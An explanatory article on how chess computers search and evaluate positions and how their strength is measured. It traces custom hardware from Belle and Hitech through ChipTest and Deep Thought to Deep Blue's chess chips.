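# Custom chess machines and PC chess programs: what special hardware bought and how soon ordinary computers caught up

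## How does a chess computer choose a move, and how is its strength measured?

From the late 1970s until 1997, the strongest chess computers were mostly custom machines with circuits built only for chess. The best known, IBM's Deep Blue, had 480 chess chips when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in May 1997. Within about a decade, PC programs sold in shops played as well on ordinary processors.

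Custom chess machines and PC programs both follow a plan that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, divides it into three parts. The move generator lists the possible moves in a position. The evaluation function gives a position a numerical score without looking further ahead. The search tries moves, replies, and replies to those replies, then carries the scores of the last positions it reaches back to the current one. Programmers measure how far ahead the search looks in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so two plies make a full move.

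The evaluation function starts with material. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the usual values in hundredths of a pawn: 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, around 500 for a rook, and 850 to 1,000 for a queen. The function then adjusts for position. An advanced pawn with no enemy pawns in its way gains value, two pawns of the same color on one file lose some, and an exposed king lowers the score considerably. Calculating each extra factor leaves less time for the search, so programs take shortcuts. Chess 4.5, a leading program of the 1970s, skipped the full calculation whenever one side was too far ahead in material for positional factors to restore the balance. Such positions are common because a search that tries every move also tries the absurd ones. Hsu estimated that in a 12-ply search of this kind, 60 to 90 percent of the final positions are off balance by more than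 a pawn.

### Minimax and alpha-beta

Suppose the computer has three possible moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions in pawns, from the computer's side:

| Computer's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +4 | +3 |
| B | +2 | +9 | +7 | +2 |
| C | +1 | +6 | +8 | +1 |

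The minimax rule assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the computer, so each move is worth the lowest number in its row. The computer plays the move with the highest value, which is A. Move B might win a queen (+9), but only if the opponent blunders. In a deeper tree, the computer works back to the present position, taking the highest value where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is.

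Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. The computer scores all three replies to A and finds that A is worth +3. It then scores the first reply to B at +2. It can skip the other two replies because the opponent can already hold B to +2 or less, which is worse than A. The first reply to C scores +1, so the computer skips the rest of C's replies too, having scored five positions instead of nine. In a larger tree, the program keeps track of two limits. Alpha is the score the computer has already secured, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to. The program abandons a position as soon as its value must fall outside these limits.

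How much this saves depends on the order of the moves. If the computer tries C, then B, then A, and takes the replies in each row from highest score to lowest, it has to score all nine.

If every position has *w* moves and the search goes *d* plies deep, plain minimax scores *w*^*d* final positions. Alpha-beta scores only 2*w*^(*d*/2) − 1 when *d* is even and the best move always comes first, which gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 for the small tree above. A typical chess position offers between 30 and 40 moves. With 35 moves, minimax scores about 1.5 million positions to search four plies, while perfectly ordered alpha-beta scores about 3 million to search eight. Good ordering therefore roughly doubles the search depth. The university lecture notes *Alpha-Beta And Other Pruning Techniques* give a much smaller gain for the average case, about 30 percent.

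A program can make a good guess at the best move before it finishes searching. It searches one ply deep, then two, then three, and begins each round with the moves that did best in the round before. It also tries early on any move that has just refuted the opponent's move in a similar position. Repeating the search adds little work because each round is several times as large as the last.

Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by the effective branching factor, which Regan puts at about 6 for well-ordered alpha-beta, roughly the square root of 35. At that rate, all the earlier rounds together add only about a fifth to the work of the final one. A machine must be six times as fast to search one ply deeper in the same time, and a thousand times as fast to gain just under four plies.

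The other way to search deeper is to reduce the factor itself. Alpha-beta never changes the result of a search, so programmers call a search full-width if it skips only the moves that alpha-beta proves irrelevant and examines all the others to a set depth. A selective search examines some moves more deeply and others less deeply or not at all. It can search much deeper with the same amount of computation, but it may miss an important move.

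### Captures, repeated positions and stored moves

A search that always stops at a fixed depth makes crude mistakes. If the last ply is a queen taking a pawn, the evaluation function counts a pawn won, even if the opponent could take the queen on the next move. Quiescence search continues past the set depth with captures, and in some programs checks, until the position is quiet. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one that lacked it but searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, while four more plies of ordinary search can multiply it by a thousand. Programs usually spend at least half their time on quiescence search, so any chess hardware has to generate captures quickly.

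Different orders of moves often lead to the same position. A transposition table stores the positions that the program has already searched and their scores, so that it does not have to search them again. To find an entry quickly, the program gives every combination of piece and square its own random 64-bit code and merges the codes of all the pieces on the board into a single number. A move changes only a few of the codes, so updating the number takes almost no time.

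An opening book is a file of prepared moves that the program plays at the start of a game without searching. An endgame table holds the exact result, with best play, of every position with a given small set of pieces. The tables grow quickly as pieces are added. Regan gives 7.1 gigabytes for a common set covering five pieces and 140 terabytes for seven.

Endgame databases also revealed things that human experts had missed. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed the ending of king and queen against king and rook for his machine Belle, and in 1978 he challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win it with the queen. Experts considered the win straightforward, and the rules allowed 50 moves. Browne failed on his first attempt, studied the ending, and captured the rook on move 50 of his second.

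### The Elo scale

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for the United States Chess Federation. The difference between two ratings predicts the share of the points each player will score, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.50. A lead of 200 points raises it to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. The international chess federation's rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) use a printed table instead of the formula, and the table gives 0.92 at 400 points.

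After an event, a player's rating changes in proportion to the gap between the actual and the expected score. A grandmaster who plays ten games against opponents rated 200 points lower is expected to score 7.6 points. If the grandmaster scores 6, FIDE multiplies the shortfall of 1.6 by ten, its factor for players who have ever reached 2400, and subtracts 16 points from the player's rating.

The same formula can be used in reverse to calculate a performance rating, which is the rating at which a player's expected score would equal their actual score. By FIDE's table, a 75 percent score against opponents with an average rating of 2500 is a performance of 2693. Few chess computers played enough humans to get a regular rating, so a performance rating is often the only kind they have.

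Among humans, 2200 is the informal threshold for a master. FIDE requires a rating of 2400 for the title of International Master and 2500 for grandmaster, plus tournament results of a set standard for each. Kasparov was the first to pass 2800, and Regan counted 11 players who had done so by 2017. In December 2026 only Magnus Carlsen was rated above 2800, at 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026).

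National rating scales differ somewhat from FIDE's and from one another. The SSDF, the Swedish Chess Computer Association, estimated that American ratings in the mid-1990s were about 150 points higher than Swedish ones for players of the same strength. Some of the early custom machines had American ratings, so their figures need care when compared with ratings on other scales.

### Putting computers on the human scale

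The Elo formula predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 300 points to everyone on a list changes none of its predictions. A list based entirely on games between computers therefore has no fixed level, and only games against humans can set one. Such games were always scarce. Regan estimates that the notable games between humans and computers under tournament conditions number in the low hundreds over 40 years, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine.

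The main long-running record for PC programs is the SSDF's rating list, which began in 1984. SSDF members play programs against each other at home on their own computers, usually in 20-game matches, at the tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours. By early 1995 they had played 41,088 games with 136 computers. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) covers 162,991 games and 435 computers.

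Each entry is a program on a particular computer. In the mid-1990s, for example, Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium had a rating of 2440, with a 95 percent chance that the true figure lay between 2391 and 2494. A rise at the top of the list can therefore come from better programs, faster processors, or both. The SSDF found that doubling the clock speed added about 70 points. Doubling the memory for the transposition table added about 7, by one programmer's estimate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* points out that the top rating jumped in 2008, when a new program and new test computers arrived together.

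The SSDF used tournament games against Swedish players to tie its list to human ratings. From 1991 to 2000 the level rested on 337 such games, all played from 1987 to 1991, and the computers' ratings drifted too high. A program's lead over other computers also shrinks against people, so a 200-point gap on the SSDF list may be worth less against human opponents. Sonas (2003) explains why in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*. A program that searches 17 moves deep has a big advantage over one that searches 15, because it finds everything the other finds and more. A human doesn't calculate nearly that far ahead, so the extra depth matters less. Programmers can also play thousands of games against older programs and fill their opening books with lines that beat them, but those lines help little against a grandmaster. Humans also learn how to play against computers.

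In August 2000 the SSDF lowered its whole list by 100 points, after comparing it with about 100 games that computers had played against humans since 1997. It had already lowered the list three times in 1985 and 1986, by 49, 23 and roughly 20 points, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. The 2000 correction was probably in the right direction, but its size is uncertain. The humans in those games had an average rating below 2400, so the results are weak evidence of how the programs would have done against elite players. The sample was also small. When the SSDF rated one computer on 94 games, it put the margin of error at 57 points either way, and a correction based on about 100 games could be off by as much. The association's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, doubted that anyone would ever settle how well SSDF ratings match human ones, because "so many games against humans will never be played."

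Some testers have since stopped using the human scale. Pohl (2026), who runs a current list of chess programs, gives ratings in "Celo", short for computer Elo, and sets the leading program, Stockfish 19, at 3905 by definition.

The strength of custom machines is even harder to measure. The SSDF tests what its members can buy or borrow, so it did not test a one-off laboratory machine like Deep Blue. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, so if it is 57 points either way after 94 games, it is about 225 after the six games of the 1997 match.

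## How did Belle and Hitech build chess into circuits?

Belle began as an ordinary program that Ken Thompson of Bell Labs started writing in 1972 for a PDP-11 minicomputer, where it searched about 200 positions per second. Thompson's colleague Joe Condon designed its first circuits in 1976. By 1980 Belle was searching 160,000 positions per second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. That 800-fold gain let it search almost four plies deeper.

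### Why circuits find moves faster

A general-purpose processor carries out its instructions largely one after another. To list the moves in a position, a program searches the squares one by one for pieces of the right color. When it finds a rook, it steps along the rank and the file until it meets another piece or the edge of the board, and each step takes several instructions. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do everything a Deep Blue chip did for one position, including evaluating it.

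Alpha-beta often needs only one good reply, so much of this work is useless. But the program has to find every capture before it can choose the one that looks best. A chess circuit can process all the squares at once, so it loses no time by computing every move to deliver just one.

Condon's 1976 move generator ran the program's loop in hardware, trying one move at a time. A register stepped through the squares until it found a friendly piece, a counter supplied that piece's possible steps one by one, and a test circuit compared each resulting move with the board. The 1980 version instead had 64 transmitters and 64 receivers, one of each per square.

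### The victim and the attacker

Deep Thought and Deep Blue used the same basic method as Belle, and Hsu describes it in detail. The circuit is an electronic chessboard with one cell per square. Each cell stores a four-bit code for the piece on its square, so the board takes 256 bits. Tiny Tapeout's *Chess*, a modern reconstruction of Belle's move generator, also uses 256 bits for the board. Wires connect the cells along the lines on which pieces move.

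Finding a move takes two cycles. In the "find victim" cycle, every piece of the side to move sends out signals in the directions it attacks. Empty cells pass on the signals of bishops, rooks and queens, while occupied cells stop them. When a signal reaches a cell, the cell's receiver outputs a priority that depends on what stands on the square. A queen ranks highest, followed by a rook, bishop, knight, pawn and empty square. A network called the arbiter selects the highest priority from all 64 cells, using a fixed order of squares to break ties.

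In the "find attacker" cycle, the victim's square sends out signals as if it held a piece that could move in every possible way. Any friendly piece that could make the matching move in reverse is a possible attacker. The least valuable piece now has the highest priority, so pawns rank first and kings last. The arbiter again selects a square, and the attacker's and victim's squares together make up a move.

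The generator doesn't check whether a move leaves the mover's own king open to capture. The machine makes the move and starts on the next position. If a signal there reaches the king of the side that just moved, the move was illegal, and the machine takes it back.

Suppose White has a rook on d1 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a queen on d5 and a knight on f5. It is White's move, and the example leaves out the kings. Letters name the files, starting from White's left, and numbers name the ranks, starting from White's side. The rook's signal travels up the d-file through three empty squares and stops at the queen. The pawn's signals go diagonally to the queen and the knight. The arbiter selects the queen as the more valuable victim. Signals then travel out from d5 and reach both the rook and the pawn. The pawn is less valuable than the rook, so the first move is pawn takes queen.

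To find the next move, the machine has to ignore the ones it has already tried. Belle kept two mask bits per square for this. One switched off the attackers already tried against the current victim, and the other switched off victims with no attackers left to try. In the example, the moves come out in this order:

| Order | Victim | Attacker | What the masks then switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queen on d5 | Pawn on e4 | The pawn, as an attacker of the queen |
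| 2 | Queen on d5 | Rook on d1 | The queen, as a victim |
| 3 | Knight on f5 | Pawn on e4 | The knight, as a victim |
| 4 to 14 | Empty squares | Pawn or rook | Each square, once every piece that can reach it has done so |

This order suits alpha-beta. If pawn takes queen refutes Black's last move, the machine never generates the other 13. It also suits quiescence search, because all the captures come before the quiet moves, so the machine can stop as soon as the arbiter selects an empty square. But it is only a rough guess at the best order. It puts a queen's capture of a protected rook ahead of a pawn's capture of an unprotected bishop, even though the pawn's capture is usually better.

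Belle had to store a separate set of masks for every ply of the search, but Hsu later found a way to avoid storing them. The last move tried shows how far the generator has got through its move order, so a circuit can work out from that move alone which squares to switch off. In software, recalculating a mask takes longer than fetching it from memory, but on a chip it was about as fast and took up less space.

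### Belle's three versions

If a program spends half its time generating moves, even an infinitely fast move generator only doubles its speed, so Thompson and Condon gradually moved more of the work from the PDP-11 into circuits. Their second version of Belle, finished in 1978, had circuits for move generation, evaluation and the transposition table, and left only the alpha-beta search to software. It searched 5,000 positions per second, still a small lead over the 3,500 of Chess 4.7, the leading university program. Belle won all four of its games at that year's North American computer championship, including the one against Chess 4.7.

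Belle's third version, from 1980, ran alpha-beta in microcode, the low-level instructions that directly control a processor's circuits. Three circuit boards generated moves and four evaluated positions, with 64 circuits working out which side controlled each square. The transposition table had a megabyte of memory. An LSI-11, a small general-purpose computer, only coordinated the work.

At 160,000 positions per second, Belle could search about 29 million positions in three minutes, the time allowed for a move. Thompson recalled in 2005 that Belle had searched eight full plies easily, and the arithmetic supports this. An eight-ply search with quiescence would take between 6 and 12 million positions if the moves were perfectly ordered, and the remaining positions allow for imperfect ordering.

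Belle won the world computer championship at Linz, Austria, in 1980. The International Computer Games Association's *Belle* page gives it 3.5 points from four games in a field of 18. It had tied with the program CHAOS and beat it in a playoff. In 1982 Belle, which cost $17,000, beat Cray Blitz, which ran on a $10 million supercomputer. That year US Customs impounded Belle on its way to an exhibition in the Soviet Union. Thompson protested that it consisted of ordinary commercial parts and had no practical military use.

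In 1983 Belle scored 8.5 points from 12 games at the US Open, a performance rating of 2363. The US Chess Federation made it a master later that year, and the title also won it a Fredkin Prize. Accounts of its actual rating vary. *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988), by Hans Berliner, who led the rival Hitech project at Carnegie Mellon University, gives Belle's highest rating as 2203. Other accounts give 2250. Thompson remembered it as "probably 2300", but had never tried to maximize it.

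Belle is usually considered the first computer master, but the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* name Cray Blitz, in 1981. Berliner wrote that Cray Blitz never achieved much on the human rating scale. Both claims could be right if the 1981 date refers to a performance rating from one good event rather than a regular rating. Cray Blitz did replace Belle as the strongest program in computer tournaments. At the 1983 world championship in New York, Belle was the favorite but scored only 3 points from 5 and finished sixth.

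### What an extra ply was worth

Thompson also used Belle to measure how much strength a machine gains from searching deeper. He played it against itself, with one side searching a ply deeper and everything else the same. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which by the Elo formula is a gap of about 240 rating points. The four-ply version scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply version, a gap of about 170.

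*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reviews this experiment and a larger one that followed. In the first, Thompson tested depths of three to eight plies over 100 games and found an average gain of 246 points per ply. In the second, Thompson and Condon played every version from four to nine plies against every other, for 300 games in all, and found an average gain of 217. In a separate test in 1985, the computer scientist Monroe Newborn had Belle search 447 positions to 11 plies and recorded when a deeper search changed its choice of move. The results closely matched those from self-play.

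Whether the gains shrank with depth is less certain. Thompson and Condon saw ratings grow more slowly than expected at the deeper levels. Hsu puts the gain at about 200 rating points per ply, with a serious decline beyond eight plies, but adds that no such decline appeared when faster machines were built. Heinz found that Thompson's data could not resolve this because each pair of versions had played only 20 games. For example, the five-ply version scored 14.5 out of 20, which gave a 95 percent range of about 20 to more than 400 points for its true advantage. Heinz estimated that detecting a decline takes at least 1,000 games per pair.

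Heinz then ran such a test with Fritz 6, a PC program, playing 14,650 games at depths of 5 to 12 plies. The seven-ply version beat the six-ply version by a margin worth 169 points, but going from 11 plies to 12 added only 84. The deeper version lost about 11 percent of its games throughout, but it won less often as the search got deeper because more games ended in draws. This is good evidence that the benefit of an extra ply declined for Fritz, but it is weaker evidence about Belle. Fritz searched selectively, so a nominal depth of 12 plies did not mean it had examined every line that far.

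Thompson estimated in the early 1980s that a machine would be world class if it searched around 12 or 13 plies deep. Belle searched eight. Each extra ply takes about six times the speed, so reaching 12 would take about 1,300 times Belle's speed, or a little over 200 million positions per second. Deep Blue averaged 200 million in 1997, and its ordinary search reached about 12 plies. It also had far more chess knowledge than Belle, so the forecast was accurate partly by luck.

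### Hitech

Hitech showed how much a machine could improve without searching faster. Berliner was a former world champion of correspondence chess, which is played by mail. Carl Ebeling, a graduate student, built most of the hardware. Belle used ordinary commercial parts, but Hitech's move generator had 64 custom chips, one for each square of the board. A Sun workstation managed the program and handled the opening book, while the special hardware did the searching.

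Hitech was already playing rated games in 1985, and Ebeling completed a thesis on its architecture in April 1986, though some accounts date its design to 1986–1988. It was about as fast as Belle. Estimates of its speed range from 120,000 to 200,000 positions per second, including a 1988 figure of 165,000, though some count moves instead of positions. The difference between the highest and lowest estimates matters little because it is worth less than a third of a ply.

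Hitech's evaluation function used hardware pattern recognizers. Each recognizer was a circuit that kept a running code for the pieces on a chosen group of squares and used it to look up a score in memory. This let Hitech score features such as weak pawn formations at every position without slowing the search much. Berliner wrote the patterns. Changing the memory's contents changed how Hitech judged positions, without requiring new chips.

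Berliner's record of its US ratings shows a fast rise and then a slow one:

| Date | Hitech's rating |
|---|---|
| October 1985 | 2233 |
| December 1985 | 2301 |
| July 1986 | 2359 |
| July 1988 | 2405 |

The last figure was the team's own estimate, and it made Hitech the first computer to pass 2400, the American threshold for a senior master. The team had rebuilt the pattern recognizers, which took about a year, and Hitech returned with the new ones in August 1987. The subtitle Berliner later gave a paper, "from master to senior master with no hardware change", is therefore not quite accurate. Hitech's speed stayed the same, and the other improvements were in software. Berliner and Murray Campbell worked on the opening book, Gordon Goetsch revised the program that supervised the search, and Campbell added a method that searches further when one move is much better than all the others.

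Berliner thought that Hitech's early ratings were too high because opponents played carelessly and threw away winning positions. By 1988 players had learned to take it seriously. About a third used their right to refuse a game against a computer, and about 80 percent of the others seemed well prepared. Some had collected and studied all the Hitech games they could find. Hitech may therefore have improved more than its rating gain of about 100 points in 30 months suggests.

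After the rebuild, Hitech played 48 rated games in the United States, with these results:

| Opponents | Hitech's wins and losses, with draws as half |
|---|---|
| Rated below 2200 | 15–0 |
| Masters, 2200 to 2399 | 14.5–6.5 |
| Senior masters, 2400 to 2499 | 3–1 |
| Top 50 US players | 1–7 |

Berliner blamed Hitech's heavy losses to the strongest players on its search depth. Players rated above 2500 could still see further ahead than Hitech in the lines that mattered, and he expected a machine to remain weaker than any group of players who could do that.

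Hitech could win impressive games against players just below that level. At the Pennsylvania State Championship in July 1988, it had to beat Ed Formanek, an International Master rated 2485, in the last round to take the title. It won a pawn in the middlegame, and an exchange of queens and rooks left it with a bishop against a knight. It then moved a pawn onto a square of the same color as its bishop. Players normally avoid this because the pawn can block the bishop, but this move began a winning sequence several moves long. Hitech won the game and finished with 4.5 points out of 5.

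That September Hitech beat Arnold Denker, a grandmaster and former US champion, by 3.5 to 0.5. Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans Berliner Was a Pioneer in Computer Chess* (2017) describes Hitech as the first computer to beat a grandmaster. The win is weaker evidence of Hitech's strength than Denker's title suggests, because he was 74, largely retired and rated 2410, almost exactly the same as Hitech, and most experts thought he had played well below his best.

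Hitech's rating of 2405 was about 200 points above Berliner's figure for Belle, though the two machines searched at nearly the same speed. By Thompson's measurements, Belle would have needed to search another ply to gain as much, which would have required a machine six times as fast. The comparison is loose because Hitech's search had changed along with its knowledge and the two machines played different opponents. Berliner's team also repeated Thompson's self-play experiment with both Hitech and a version with less chess knowledge, called Lotech. An extra ply added 195 points to Hitech's rating and 232 to Lotech's. This might mean that knowledge partly substitutes for depth, but with only 16 games per pairing, the difference could easily be chance.

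Faster hardware was already available at the same university. In 1987 Hsu, a graduate student there, published a design for a complete move generator on one chip, using Belle's method. Berliner acknowledged in 1988 that new single-chip hardware could run six times as fast as Hitech.

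## How did Deep Thought grow into Deep Blue?

Between 1986 and 1997, Feng-hsiung Hsu and a small, changing group of colleagues built five chess machines:

| Machine | Year | Chess processors | Positions per second | What the evaluation function scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986–1987 | 1 | 400,000–500,000 | Piece placement |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2 | 700,000–750,000 | Four groups of features, with about 120 adjustable values |
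| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | Up to 24 | 3–5 million, with 14 processors | More features than Deep Thought |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million | About 6,400 features |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million | Over 8,000 features |

The first three machines used Hsu's single-chip move generator and did the rest of the work in other circuits and in software. The two Deep Blues used a later chip that also evaluated positions and ran part of the search.

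### One chip instead of 64

Hsu started work on the move generator in June 1985 as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon. He kept Belle's method of finding a victim and then an attacker, but refined the circuits to fit on one chip. He spent six months on the design and waited four more for the first working chips. Hsu (1987), in *A two-million moves/s CMOS single-chip chess move generator*, describes a chip just under 7 millimeters on each side, with 36,000 transistors. It used less than half a watt and produced up to two million moves per second, ten times as many as Hitech's 64 chips.

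Belle and Hitech had to send signals between components across circuit boards, which takes much longer than sending them across a chip. A single chip was also cheap and easy to copy, so a machine could have several searching at once. Thomas Anantharaman, another graduate student, connected the move-generator chip to a simple chess program he had written for a workstation. The program sped up considerably but still searched only 50,000 positions per second, because software did everything except generate moves.

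The students built a simple search engine around the chip and called the machine ChipTest. They had seven weeks before the 1986 North American computer championship, so Hsu left out castling and the rule allowing a draw claim when a position occurs three times. A workstation that handled both rules searched the first few plies, and the special hardware searched the rest. Murray Campbell, who had played competitive chess, worked on the evaluation function. ChipTest still had many bugs at the championship and scored only half the possible points. A year later it was searching 400,000 to 500,000 positions per second, and it won every game at the 1987 championship, including one against the reigning world computer champion, Cray Blitz.

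### Singular extensions

At the 1986 event, Hsu had watched two other programs play into a long line in which each side had only one good move at every turn. Neither program could determine which side would come out ahead. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* identifies the programs as Bebe and Lachex, and Bebe's position turned out to be lost.

Hsu's remedy was to search deeper wherever a player has only one good move. After finding the best move in a position, the program searches all the other moves to a smaller depth and checks whether any comes within a set margin of the best move's value. If none does, the best move is "singular", and the program searches it again to a greater depth. The test needs no chess knowledge, and it takes fairly little computation because the program doesn't have to find the exact values of the other moves.

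Singular extensions help with a common weakness of fixed-depth search. A defender with a trapped bishop can often delay its loss with a series of forced exchanges or threats, until the capture lies just beyond the search depth. The defender usually has fewer good replies as the line goes on, so the extensions keep the search going until the bishop is captured. In one game, singular extensions let the machine announce a forced mate within 19 moves.

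There is also a theoretical case for singular extensions, which put more of the search into positions that depend on a single move. Günther Schrüfer proved in 1988 that, in a simplified game where every final position is a win or a loss, searching deeper can make the results worse if too many positions are of this kind. This can happen once their share reaches one divided by the number of available moves, or just under 3 percent with 36 moves.

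ChipTest's rivals mostly credited its 1987 title to speed. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) argued that the extensions mattered more. The championship was too short to settle the question, but later results fit their view. Hitech and Deep Thought, which searched selectively, played better than Belle's self-play results predicted for machines of their speed. In 2009, Stockfish, a free PC program, adopted a restricted form of the extensions.

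### Deep Thought

ChipTest's successor, Deep Thought, had two processors on a single circuit board. Each was hardly faster than ChipTest's, but better control of the search made it about 30 percent more efficient. Deep Thought's evaluation circuits scored piece placement, pawn structure, passed pawns (those with no enemy pawns in their way), and the arrangement of pawns and rooks on each file.

Programmers usually set the weights of such features by hand. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) describes two ways of setting them automatically from 900 games between masters. The first changed one weight at a time. The machine searched every position in the games five or six plies deep and counted how often it chose the master's move. If a change raised the count, the program moved the weight further in the same direction. Tuning all 120 or so weights this way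 would have taken years.

Andreas Nowatzyk, the fourth member of the team, found a faster way to set the evaluation weights. A position's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The position after the move a grandmaster chose should usually score higher than the positions after the alternatives. Nowatzyk's program looked for the weights that fitted these comparisons with the smallest average squared error. It adjusted all the weights together and took only a few days. The team thought the resulting evaluation was at least as good as the hand-tuned ones in Hitech and Cray Blitz, but worse than those in the best commercial programs.

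In November 1988 Deep Thought tied for first place with the grandmaster Anthony Miles at a tournament in Long Beach, California. It won six games, drew one and lost one. One of its wins was against Bent Larsen, a grandmaster who had once contended for the world title. Hitech had beaten the retired grandmaster Arnold Denker in a match two months earlier, but Larsen was a much stronger opponent.

By the summer of 1990 Deep Thought had scored 50 percent in 10 tournament-pace games against grandmasters and 86 percent in 14 games against International Masters. Its American rating was 2552, and its performance since reaching full speed in August 1988 was above 2600. It won all five of its games at the 1989 world computer championship. *ComputerChess History* (Marsland and Schaeffer, 1990) describes its 4–0 win that December over David Levy, an International Master who had been daring programmers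 to beat him for 20 years. Levy played in London, and Deep Thought's moves arrived by telephone from Pittsburgh.

In October 1989 Garry Kasparov played two games in New York against an experimental six-processor version of Deep Thought, which could search more than two million positions per second, and won both easily. Because the new software had faults, the team went back to two processors for a game against the former world champion Anatoly Karpov in February 1990. Deep Thought played well for 50 moves but then lost from a drawn position.

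### How much faster did the machine need to be?

Hsu and Campbell joined IBM in 1989. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, explain how they estimated the speed needed to match Kasparov. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher than Deep Thought's. He had also studied all of its games before the match, and they thought this might be worth another 200 points. Each extra ply had been worth about 200 points and required about six times the speed:

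- Rating gap: 350 + 200 = 550 points
- Extra depth: 550 ÷ 200 = 2.75 plies, rounded up to 3
- Speed: 700,000 × 6³ = about 150 million positions per second

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Without the rounding, it falls to just under 100 million. An error of 100 points in the rating gap changes it by a factor of about 2.4. The 200 points for preparation were a guess, and the calculation assumed that extra plies would remain as valuable at greater depths.

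In 1990, Hsu and colleagues made a bolder public forecast. They planned a machine with 1,000 new chips that would search a billion positions per second, looking 14 or 15 plies ahead in most positions and 30 to 60 in forcing lines. Each extra ply takes six times the speed, so going from 750,000 to a billion positions per second would add four plies, worth 800 rating points. They therefore predicted a rating of 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record, and thought the machine might beat him as early as 1992. Kasparov accepted that a machine this fast might defeat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He expected the best players to prepare for its weaknesses.

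Berliner also doubted that speed would be enough. After self-play experiments with Hitech, he and his colleagues concluded in 1990 that searching deeper without adding knowledge "will not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess" (quoted by Regan). Campbell coauthored both this paper and the one that forecast a rating of 3400.

The two sides argued that spring on Usenet, an early internet discussion system. Berliner (1990), in *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall*, announced that Hitech had scored five points from six games against strong humans in the Netherlands and had beaten David Bronstein, who drew a world championship match in 1951. Berliner credited chess patterns added without any increase in speed. Hsu replied that Hitech's rating of 2413 was roughly what its speed alone would predict. "I personally do believe that speed alone is enough," he added, though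 he didn't think it should be the only emphasis.

Berliner replied that commercial chess computers were at least ten times slower than Hitech, so by Hsu's reasoning they should have been rated around 2100, but they were much stronger. Hsu agreed that they had "something extra" that both Hitech and Deep Thought lacked. He estimated that the best commercial programs were about 300 points stronger than the university machines would have been at the same speed. By his own rule, a machine would have to become about 15 times as fast to gain that much.

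### Deep Thought 2 and the new chip

IBM's team first built an interim machine, Deep Thought 2, which was finished in 1991. It had more chess knowledge in its processors and completely new software. Joseph Hoane, who replaced Anantharaman in late 1990, took over the search program. Each processor could search 500,000 positions per second by itself, but the usual 14 together searched three to five million per second, short of their combined capacity of seven million.

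The machine's early results against people were mixed. It scored only 2.5 points from seven games at Hannover in 1991. In 1993, under the name Deep Blue, it scored 1.5 from four against Larsen and 4.5 from nine in Copenhagen. By 1995 the team rated it close to 2600 on the international scale, about 200 points below Kasparov.

Hsu and colleagues concluded that the hardware had to contain the long-range chess knowledge that search could not supply, and that a machine that searched deeper needed to be more selective. They applied both lessons in a new chip, which was a complete chess machine. It took more than three years to design, compared with about six months for the old move generator. The first version had about a million transistors and the second had 1.5 million. The evaluation function took up two-thirds of the first version.

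In 1995 the team planned to put 1,024 of these chips in a rack with the footprint of an office refrigerator. Each chip would search three to five million positions per second. Using about 30 percent of the total capacity, the machine would have reached the billion positions per second forecast in 1990. IBM never built it. The team instead put the chips into an RS/6000 SP, an IBM supercomputer made of many linked workstations. The 1995 paper had mentioned a similar arrangement with up to 512 chips but said there was no plan to build it. The 1996 machine had 36 workstations and 216 chips, each chip searching 1.6 to 2 million positions per second.

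### How the chip judged a position

The chip had a fast evaluation function and a slow one. The fast one took a single clock cycle and covered the largest and simplest terms. It kept a running total of the values of all the pieces on their squares. When a piece moved, the chip subtracted its value on the old square and added its value on the new one. Other circuits checked whether a passed pawn could reach the last rank before the enemy king caught it, and looked up certain endings in permanent memory.

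The slow evaluation scanned the board one file at a time, taking eight cycles for the files and three more to finish. It used over 40 small memories to look up the values of what it found. It scored features such as pinned pieces, trapped pieces, control of squares, pawn structure and king safety. Before the king had castled, for example, the chip calculated a safety score for castling on each side and another for staying in the center, then combined them according to how safe each place was and how easily the king could still castle.

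The chip tested whether a position was better or worse than a single value, without finding its exact score. Like Chess 4.5, it skipped the slow part of the evaluation when that part could not change the answer. In deep searches, only about 15 percent of positions needed the full calculation. To help decide when to skip it, the chip kept a smoothed average of recent scores from the slow part, since closely related positions usually get similar ones.

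On average, the chip spent about ten cycles on a position. A cycle took 40 to 50 billionths of a second, which gives 2 to 2.5 million positions per second.

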